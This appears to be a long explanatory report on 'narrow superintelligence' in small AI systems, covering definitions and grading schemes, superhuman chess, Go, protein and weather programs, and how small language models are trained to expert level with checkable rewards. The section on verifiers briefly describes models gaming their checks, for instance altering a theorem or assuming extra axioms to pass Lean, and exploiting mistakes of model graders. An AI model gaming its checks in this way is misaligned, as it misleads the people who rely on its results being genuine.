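# Narrow superintelligence in compact AI systems: meaning, feasibility, evaluation and risk

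## What would count as a narrow superintelligence?

A narrow superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds human experts in one bounded domain, whatever its abilities in other domains. Writers on AI usually keep the two ideas in this phrase separate, using "superintelligence" for a machine that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking and "narrow AI" for a program built for one job. Programs built for one job have beaten the best people at a few jobs since the 1990s. Combining the two ideas matters because a system with one job might be far smaller than a system with many, and anyone who obtains a small system can copy it and run it cheaply. Whether a system qualifies depends on how one defines "domain", "expert" and "far", and published definitions differ.

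### Models, training and specialists

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input (a chess position, a patient's history, a question in English) into an output. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Even a small language model has a few billion of them. To set their values, a training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next example. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing.

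Training on such a broad collection produces a base model, which contains some information about almost every subject. Developers then adapt it. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on a smaller set of selected examples, such as worked radiology cases, which changes its parameters. A specialist is a model built or trained for one domain, while a generalist is meant for many. Some specialists don't start from a base model. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned by playing against itself. A specialist adapted from a general language model usually keeps some of its earlier abilities, so the term describes what the model is for and doesn't imply that it can only work in that domain.

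A domain is a stated set of tasks with stated inputs, outputs and standards of success. "Medicine" is too vague to be a domain, but "read a written case history, order tests, and name the disease that the hospital later confirmed" is specific enough.

### From "virtually all domains" to one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in 2014: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reports that Bostrom also envisages "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in particular domains but have no application outside them. The paper's examples are AlphaZero and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue is the narrower of the two because it played only chess.

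The thought that such specialists might be small is nearly as old. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, imagined compressing a powerful AI into the smallest system that could still learn, and then teaching copies of it one specialised subject each. Theorem proving was one of the subjects, and the design of hypersonic aircraft another. (MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the fewest bits that suffice to write something down. Drexler's "distillation" is this compression, whereas the word now usually means training a small model to imitate a large one's outputs.)

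A Princeton group has since made the idea central to a research programme. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes building "domain-specific superintelligence" from small language models, for example of 3 to 32 billion parameters, that learn from explicit maps of a field's concepts. The paper uses "super-human" literally, but only for performance within the chosen domain. This definition leaves a lot open, since it could cover both a model that outperforms the average family doctor and one that outperforms a whole teaching hospital.

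An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November, so the term no longer implies a comparison in US government usage.

### Grades of performance

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) provides a more exact vocabulary in its framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The framework sorts AI systems by breadth and performance. These are its levels for narrow systems, with some of the paper's examples.

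| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; IBM's Watson |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, a Go program |
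| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaZero; the chess program Stockfish |

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent. Level 5 comes closest to a narrow superintelligence, but it requires no margin, so a program only slightly better than the best living player qualifies. It also compares the program only with individuals, so it doesn't show whether the program would outperform a team.

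Morris and colleagues call the placements in *Position* approximate. They put Deep Blue at Level 4, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, presents it as an early case of superhuman performance. The two papers probably differ over how much one victory over one champion proves. A grade can also depend on who uses the system. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

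Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an online reference entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last updated in June 2016, divides the top of the scale more finely. A par-human system performs about as well as most people. A weakly superhuman system is better than everybody most of the time, and better than most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats everybody by a significant margin. Above that is the optimal system, which cannot be improved on. The 1997 version of Deep Blue fits "weakly superhuman" fairly well, and using that grade removes much of the disagreement about it.

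The optimal grade exists because performance in some domains has a maximum. No machine can outplay a careful adult at tic-tac-toe, because a careful adult can play perfectly and perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A narrow superintelligence at tic-tac-toe is therefore impossible. In other domains, a system can exceed the best humans by no more than the gap between their performance and perfect performance.

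Arbital reserves "superintelligence" for systems that are strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, but one of its criteria works just as well in a single domain. It requires that no person or group can predict in which direction the system's estimates will be wrong. This should be about as hard as predicting, without private information, that Microsoft's shares will rise 20% in six months. A diagnostic system with a better average score than any panel of doctors would fail this test if a panel could still reliably correct it on rare drug reactions.

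### Beating a coordinated group

Beating every expert individually is much easier than beating experts who work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and machines, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain, and "superintelligent" if it dominates every mix of human capabilities that a firm could assemble. However, the model represents a mix by the average of its members, so in a single domain a team can never score higher than its best member. Real teams do outperform their best member, by dividing the work and catching each other's mistakes.

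*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets a far higher bar. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. The paper's example is tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, that means surpassing 200,000 person-years of work in perhaps a year or less.

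The 2010 date keeps the standard fixed. People with better tools perform better, so a human benchmark without a date would keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem, which they couldn't do with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a system that performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people helping it. They set this definition aside, partly because it might be considerably stricter.

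Genewein and colleagues apply their bar to virtually all domains, and they expressly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which they regard as superhuman only in single domains. This report adapts the bar to a single domain, which they do not propose. The adapted bar keeps the coordinated experts, the decade and the speed, but drops the breadth. It is still very demanding, and it is hypothetical because nobody is going to convene twenty thousand cardiologists for ten years to evaluate an AI system.

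### A definition with four blanks

According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), "human-level intelligence" does not define a property because the phrase doesn't specify the class of humans, the distribution of tasks or the resource budget. "Superhuman" has the same problem. Google DeepMind researchers have used at least three human baselines. Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with an army of experts. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Each choice suits its purpose, but "superhuman at diagnosis" would mean something different in each paper.

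A usable definition therefore has blanks, and a tester should fill them before looking at any results:

*A system is a narrow superintelligence in [domain] if it outperforms [human comparison group], when both work with [stated resources], by [stated margin].*

Resources include time, money, information and tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether to allow tools, suggesting that it depends on the task. In their example, a tester deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

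The margin by which a system outperforms humans needs a unit as well as a size. A chess program that plays as well as the champion in a hundredth of the time is superhuman only in speed. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence of one form, such as a very fast one, could in time develop the technology for the others. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted this in a Gresham College lecture, on the grounds that faster processors had not by themselves improved the quality of AI. In either case, accuracy and speed should be reported separately. A threshold like "better than every human" also poses a statistical problem, because it depends on the maximum human score, and Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify.

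*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Yann LeCun and co-authors, 2026) proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new skills instead of comparing it with humans. That may be a better goal for research, but it cannot show whether a machine could do the work of a group of experts.

The table fills in the blanks for chess and medical diagnosis. In the first three rows, the domain is standard chess and the system is a current version of Stockfish. In the last three, the domain is the diagnosis of difficult published cases and the system is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's experimental diagnostic system.

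| Human comparison group | Resources | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world champion | Tournament clock, no computer | Wins nearly every game | Yes |
| The world champion | Same clock, plus a copy of Stockfish on equal hardware | Wins nearly every game | No |
| 20,000 players and programmers | Ten years and the technology of 2010 | Wins most games | Untested |
| Generalist physicians | Reference materials | 30 percentage points | Yes |
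| A panel of specialists in the relevant fields | Reference materials and discussion | 30 percentage points | Unknown |
| The same panel | The same, plus MAI-DxO's answers | 30 percentage points | Very probably no |

In the second row, the champion can play as well as the program by copying its moves. Genewein and colleagues fixed a date because of a larger version of this problem. The third row favours the machine less than it seems to, because Deep Blue won its match thirteen years before 2010. The experts would therefore have strong chess programs and a decade to improve them, and the contest would be between two engines. If perfect chess is a draw, as most strong players believe, the better engine might also win too few games to show that it is better.

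The diagnostic cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists them among the tasks on which AI has passed the expert baseline, but notes that the baseline consisted of generalist physicians who could not search for information. The later published version of the study removed part of that handicap by giving the generalists reference materials. Microsoft AI reported in October 2026, in "Building Medical Superintelligence", that its system got 83% of the very hard cases right, against 36% for these generalists. But a generalist who met such a patient in a hospital would normally call in a specialist, and the study did not give the physicians that option. The result therefore shows that the system outperformed generalists on cases they would usually refer to someone else.

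The first blank matters here as much as the second. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, so changing only the set of cases cut the gap from 47 points to 33. A tester who required a 40-point margin would have reached opposite verdicts on the two sets.

### Narrow systems and uneven generalists

A system can be superhuman in one domain without being narrow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading general-purpose models now outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects, but not yet general enough to meet their definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues grade a general system by its performance on most tasks, and allow that it may perform at a higher level on some of them.

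Some definitions of "narrow" require a system to be incapable outside its domain. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes narrow AI as excelling in its own domain but lacking both general intelligence and the ability to transfer what it has learned. By that definition, a fine-tuned language model that reads heart scans better than any cardiologist is not narrow if it can also write passable poetry. In the working definition above, "narrow" describes only the domain in which the system outperforms experts, so a generalist system can qualify. Whether a system is a specialist is a separate question that depends on how and for what purpose its developers made it, and a claim that it can do nothing else needs its own evidence.

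Breadth also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality rather than a choice between narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their scheme as five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. AlphaZero, which plays three board games, is broader than Deep Blue, which plays only chess. A language model fine-tuned for cardiology is broader than either, but still far from doing most of what people do.

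### What "compact" can mean

People who call an AI system small may have in mind its total parameters, its active parameters or the cost of running everything it needs.

A model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it occupies. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A model with 32 billion takes up 64 gigabytes and needs two or three ordinary graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, unless its owner stores each parameter less precisely.

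A model's active parameters are those it uses for each piece of text. Many language models contain groups of parameters and use only a few groups at each step. A model with 100 billion parameters in total and 5 billion active does roughly as much arithmetic as a 5-billion-parameter model, but all 100 billion (200 gigabytes) must be ready for use, which makes it hard to fit on a desktop computer. Belova and colleagues apply the same principle to a collection of models. In their design, an orchestrating model splits up a question, such as the evaluation of a new drug, and passes the parts to specialists in law and biochemistry, while the other specialists stay idle. If such a collection held twenty specialists of 8 billion parameters each, a question for two of them would use 16 billion parameters, plus the orchestrator's, out of a stored total of more than 160 billion.

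Neither count includes the search, databases and other tools a model uses to produce an answer. A chess program examines a great many positions before it moves, and AlphaFold consults large databases of known protein sequences. A language model may write a thousand attempts at a proof and keep the one that passes a check. Computation done while answering is called test-time compute, and it can make even a tiny model expensive to run. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede the odd implication that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But if tools contribute to a system's score, the computation they need should count towards its size. A compact system is therefore one whose model and necessary tools can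 together run on one or a few ordinary graphics processors, which excludes a 3-billion-parameter model that needs a data centre to sift its guesses.

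## Which specialised systems already outperform the best humans, and how large are they?

The clearest cases are chess and Go, where programs with tens of millions of parameters beat every human player. Networks of about the same size predict protein shapes and the next ten days' weather better than earlier methods, but those methods were mostly computer programs too, so "superhuman" fits these networks less well. All these systems are far smaller than even the small language models that Belova and colleagues have in mind.

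### Chess on a laptop

Stockfish is a free chess program with two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries sequences of moves and replies, and abandons a line once it finds that the opponent has a strong enough answer. The evaluation scores the positions the search reaches. Experts used to write the evaluation by hand, but in September 2020, version 12 introduced a small neural network for the job. This made the program about 130 rating points stronger while it still ran on ordinary laptops, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). Human players had sometimes doubted the program's judgement before the change, but afterwards they could take its recommended move as the best one.

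Stockfish's early neural network had 10.5 million parameters in its first layer and only 17,500 in the rest, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021). The network is fast because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust the first layer's totals instead of recomputing them. Stockfish could still examine 50 million positions a second.

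Stockfish's networks have since grown. The announcement of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, reports a gain of up to 44 points over version 18 but gives no parameter count. In a January 2026 forum thread, *Threat inputs and engine eval stability*, chess programmers compared networks of 100 and 300 megabytes with a similar kind of input. The smaller would hold 50 to 100 million parameters at one or two bytes each, which is probably the right order of magnitude for Stockfish.

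### How large is the lead over people?

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, so E is 1/1.018, or about 0.98. The stronger player should take 98 points from 100 games, for instance by winning 96 and drawing 4.

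*PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692 and the original Stockfish 2747. By the formula, the original would expect less than half a point from 100 games against its descendant. Magnus Carlsen led the human list on 1 March 2026 with 2840, as *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) records, and it is tempting to subtract that from 3692 and announce a lead of 852. But people earn their ratings against people and programs earn theirs against programs. The formula only gives meaning to differences within one pool of players. The level of a pool is arbitrary, as one can see from the lists that Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, published for two variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points on one list and 3829 on the other. (On the first list a rival program, Reckless, is 8 points ahead of it, which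 is within the margin of error.)

Chess programs now beat people so easily that the two rarely play on even terms. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles, plays people with a handicap instead. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reported 16 fast games in which Leela started without a knight against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the two or three best players in the world. Nakamura won one, drew two and lost thirteen, a score of 12.5%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 340 points for Leela, even without the knight. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 550 points. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura later lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook.

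In March 2026, the chess program Leela played without its queen against masters and grandmasters who played without a knight. They played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second per move, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program ran on home computers with high-end gaming graphics cards.

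The engine does better in faster games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), a grandmaster named Liang, also playing with an extra knight, drew four games and lost six at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the remaining four games in the match. Kaufman guessed that knight odds would be about even for Nakamura at ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Even then, the engine's margin would be enormous, since a grandmaster who loses a knight for nothing against another grandmaster normally resigns.

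### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network can play this well without looking ahead. They used a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. Stockfish 16 scored every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion scores, and the transformer learned to predict them. To play, it predicts a score for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without examining any replies.

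The model solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. Strong humans have similar ratings there. According to Leela Chess Zero, Xiong was rated above 2850 and another participant, the international master Kacper Drozdowski, above 2900. So the model plays fast chess at grandmaster level but isn't superhuman. It also had help from Stockfish. When the model gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, Stockfish checked this and chose among them. Without this help, the model sometimes played indecisively in won positions and failed to win.

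Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues give three possible explanations: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and programs may punish its occasional blunders more severely.

The comparison by Ruoss and colleagues also shows how much search can substitute for size. In their tournament, an AlphaZero network of 27.6 million parameters scored 1992 when it judged positions without search, and 2470 when it could simulate 400 lines of play. The transformer, with ten times the parameters and no search, scored 2299. Shrinking it to 9 million parameters lowered its score by about 270 points, less than removing search lowered AlphaZero's. These gaps are rough because the programs differed in training and inputs. Design also matters. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the chess-specific transformers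 in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the largest of which has 240 million parameters, play better at similar size with less computation.

A model trained this way is unlikely to become much better than the program it imitates. To play better than the best existing player, a system needs some other source of good examples.

### Self-play with search

AlphaZero made its own. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and repeated the following cycle.

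1. The network receives a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, which serves as a proposal, and a value *v* between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win).
2. A search tests the proposal. It plays out a line in memory, choosing at each step the move with the highest Q + c·P·√N/(1+n). Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. The formula favours moves that have worked well, along with promising moves that the search has barely tried.
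3. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into every move that led there. AlphaZero did this 800 times per move in training.
4. The program plays a move, usually one that the search tried often, and continues against itself until the game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or 1.
5. Training then adjusts the network so that *v* moves towards *z*, and the proposal moves towards the share of tries that the search gave each move. The quantity to minimise is (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where π is the search's share for a move and p the network's probability. (A small extra term discourages very large parameters.)

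Suppose the network gives a rook capture a probability of 60% and a quiet king move 10%. The search shows that the capture loses the queen three moves later, so 600 of its 800 tries go to the king move. Training then pushes the network's probability for the king move from 10% towards 75%, its share of the tries. Next time, the network gives the king move a higher probability from the start, and the search can look further ahead from there. Each improvement in the network therefore improves the search, whose results become the next training examples.

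DeepMind's AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million chess games against itself. In late 2017 it beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics objected to the match conditions, including a fixed minute per move and no opening library for Stockfish. In a second match of 1,000 games, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of closer to 50 points. It played on four of Google's AI chips, but generating its training games had taken 5,000.

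Stockfish has since benefited indirectly from the same method. The Stockfish project trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. The laptop program's ability to evaluate positions therefore comes partly from a network that people normally run on a graphics card.

### Go

AlphaZero played no formal Go match against a person, so the evidence that it outperforms the best humans comes from a chain of matches. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0 the following year, and AlphaZero then won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. The 100–0 result leaves little reasonable doubt about AlphaZero's general strength, although such comparisons can fail, since A may beat B and B beat C while C has a style that troubles A. AlphaZero's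 network had about 23 million parameters, based on the published layer sizes.

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu introduced in 2019, greatly reduced the computing power the method needed. It learned by self-play for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which had used thousands. ELF OpenGo had beaten top professionals 20–0, so the comparison between KataGo and humans is again indirect, but it runs through only one other program. KataGo's networks have mostly had a few tens of millions of parameters, and one gaming graphics card can easily run them. The project has kept releasing stronger networks, although other researchers have trained programs that beat KataGo with tactics that wouldn't fool a decent amateur.

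### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory often takes months or years. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, research groups try to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published.

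In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting protein structures. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best group. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The network has roughly 93 million parameters and fits on one graphics processor. Its full sequence databases take up more than 2 terabytes, but fit on an ordinary hard disk.

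AlphaFold beat roughly a hundred research groups that used their own software, some of which spent weeks refining predictions by hand. This was closer to a contest with expert teams than anything in chess, although the teams competed with each other and did not pool their work. There is no unaided human champion to compare it with, because nobody can work out how a protein folds in their head. The contest scored predictions against laboratory measurements, so it could not show that AlphaFold was more accurate than the experimenters, though AlphaFold can beat them on speed and cost. Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman in its domain, which is fair for prediction but not for finding out a protein's shape by whatever method works best.

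AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the predictions to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its competitors were again other programs, including the docking software that chemists use to fit a drug into a protein. In that year's CASP round, most leading groups built on AlphaFold's methods.

### Weather

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of atmospheric physics, whereas GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and feeds each prediction back in until it reaches ten days. The network has 36.7 million parameters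 and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip.

Its successors produce many possible forecasts at once, which shows how uncertain the weather is. GenCast (2024) beat the European centre's set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 such targets. Google reported in November 2025 that WeatherNext 2 improved on its predecessor for 99.9% of variables and times. The European centre began running a learned model alongside its physical one in February 2025.

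None of these tests included a human forecaster. Forecasters already work from the supercomputer's output, so a model that beats the supercomputer very probably beats a person without one. The tests don't show whether it beats a forecaster who corrects the output using local knowledge. GraphCast also needs an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, which weather agencies assemble from satellites, balloons and ground stations using large computers. Anyone can copy the network onto a desktop machine, but it would be useless there without new data from the agencies every day.

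| System | Parameters | Hardware to run it | Compared with | Margin | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | About 10.5 million in 2020; probably 50 to 100 million now | Laptop | Mostly other programs | Version 19 up to 44 Elo above version 18 | Version 19 is the 2026 release, with close rivals |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 270 million | One graphics processor should suffice | People and programs on Lichess | None over top humans; rated 2895 against people | Leela's networks are stronger at similar size |
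| AlphaZero | About 23 million (Go), 27.6 million (chess version tested later) | Four AI chips | Stockfish; AlphaGo Zero | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 chess games; 61% in Go | Superseded by open programs |
| KataGo | Tens of millions | One graphics card | ELF OpenGo | Stronger after 19 days' training | Stronger networks since 2019 |
| AlphaFold 2 | About 93 million | One graphics processor, 2 terabytes of disk | About 100 research groups | Error of 0.96 against 2.8 ångströms | AlphaFold 3 in 2024 |
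| GraphCast | 36.7 million | One AI chip, plus a supply of weather data | Supercomputer forecast | Better on 90% of targets | GenCast in 2024, WeatherNext 2 in 2025 |

### What these domains have in common

Each of these tasks has either exact rules or a great many measurements. A program given the rules of Go can generate as many games as its computing budget allows. AlphaFold had well over 100,000 measured protein structures to learn from, and GraphCast had decades of weather data. Results are also easy to score, since a computer can recognise checkmate instantly and a temperature forecast can be checked the next day. The inputs have a fixed format as well. A chess position consists of the contents of 64 squares and a few facts, such as castling rights and past repetitions, so nothing important is missing or in dispute.

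Chess programs outperform the best humans partly because humans are weak at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, and that writing a much stronger program is no longer especially difficult.

Much professional work lacks at least one of these properties. A barrister cannot replay a trial with a different closing speech to see whether the jury would have acquitted. A psychotherapist's results take months to appear and depend on things the patient may never mention. Company strategy has few comparable cases, and the market changes between them. In medicine, reading a scan involves a fixed input and often a later biopsy to check against, but deciding how to treat a frail patient with four illnesses involves neither. Mathematical proof and programming come closest to chess because a computer can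 check a finished proof or run a program's tests, even though the work is in language and symbols.

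## How can a small language model be trained to expert level when answers can be checked?

Developers start from a model that already has some skill, fine-tune it on worked solutions, reward it for new answers that pass a check, and then let it make many attempts at each problem. In 2026 several groups applied this method to models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some of these models match or beat models a hundred times their size on mathematical proofs and on one narrow programming task. However, many of the comparisons give the small model an advantage, and none includes a group of professional experts.

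### A base model and worked solutions

Training a model by rewarding correct answers works only if the model sometimes produces them. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to train Seed-Coder, a programming model with 8 billion parameters, to speed up programs that run on graphics processors. Before training, none of the model's 928 outputs on the main version of this task was correct, so rewarding correct answers would have achieved nothing.

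Fine-tuning on worked solutions gets a model past this point. The model still learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), but the text is now the solution to a given problem. Tang and colleagues weighted an error in a number that decides whether the program runs four times as heavily as an error in the accompanying explanation. After fine-tuning on about 106,000 examples, 89% of the model's outputs were correct on tasks it had not seen.

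In distillation, a small model is trained on worked solutions written by a larger one. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. They kept the incorrect proofs because even a wrong proof might show something about how to write one. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used 338,000 examples from another large DeepSeek model to train SU-01, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Some examples were critiques or corrected versions of solutions, because SU-01 would later have to check and repair its own work.

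Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. SU-01 became better at proofs after this stage, but its score on problems with a single final answer fell from 69% to 60%. QED-Nano started to produce rambling outputs, sometimes hundreds of thousands of tokens long, although no training example was longer than 45,000. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) took a model that was good at competition mathematics and fine-tuned it on two textbooks relevant to optimisation theory, which they had translated into a computer-checkable language. The model then proved fewer optimisation theorems than before. Its results improved after they added a much larger set of proofs that the model had found itself and a program had checked, and trained it to avoid valid steps that made no progress. The final version solved more than 55% of 400 test problems.

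The order of the examples also matters. In a trial by Li, Zhan and colleagues, a model trained on the least familiar solutions first in each pass scored 56% on final-answer problems, compared with 40% for a random order and 24% for the most familiar first. Unfamiliar examples may do the most harm when no familiar ones follow them. This would also fit the trouble with the textbooks, but the two experiments differ too much to settle it.

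### Learning from its own attempts

A fine-tuned model imitates its examples. To go further, developers use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards: the model writes several attempts at the same problem, a verifier marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual way to turn marks into training signals is group-relative scoring, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, write as

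score = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 succeed. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

- Each success scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training then raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts, and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures about a third as strongly. The scores add up to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have scored +2.65 and the failures −0.38 each, so a rare success gets a bigger push. (SU-01's developers left out the division, which gives +0.75 and −0.25 in the first example.)

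If all 8 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore choose problems of medium difficulty. Qu and colleagues removed problems that their base model solved at least 70% of the time or never solved. They also raised the number of attempts per problem to 16, and only 2 or 3% of the problems then had no successful attempt.

A single score for a whole attempt doesn't distinguish the useful steps from the rest. A proof may run to 50,000 tokens, and if it succeeds, training reinforces its detours along with its good ideas. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successes than in failures. Yang and colleagues supplemented group-relative scoring with a method that compares the model with a stronger version of itself and gives each token its own score. In a test on competition mathematics, this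 raised the model's score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 training steps, while group-relative scoring had reached 91.0% after 25. The difference is small, but the method also helped recover skills that the model had lost in earlier training.

Rewards can include partial credit. Tang and colleagues gave 0.05 to an output that their software could read, 0.35 to one that compiled and ran but gave wrong results, and at least 1 to a correct program, with a bonus for speed. Partial credit lets the model learn before it can write correct programs, and under this scheme an incorrect program never scores higher than a correct one.

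### What does the checking?

Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. The strictest verifiers in these experiments use Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a small, well-tested program can check every step. Even with Lean, a model can be rewarded without proving the theorem. For *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) had to add a separate check for outputs that altered the theorem or assumed extra axioms.

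Tang and colleagues checked each program by running it on one set of random inputs and comparing its results with the original's. This catches most errors, but a program that fails only on unusual values could pass.

QED-Nano and SU-01 write their proofs in ordinary mathematical English, which no program can check reliably, so other language models graded them. For QED-Nano, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem, and a model with 20 billion parameters applied it. For SU-01, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded each proof as pass or fail. These rewards are less reliable than those from checking a Lean proof, because the grader can make mistakes and training may teach the model to exploit them.

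### Many attempts at one problem

After training, test-time compute can raise the score further. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 10% chance per try, 32 tries give 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. With a 1% chance they give 28%.

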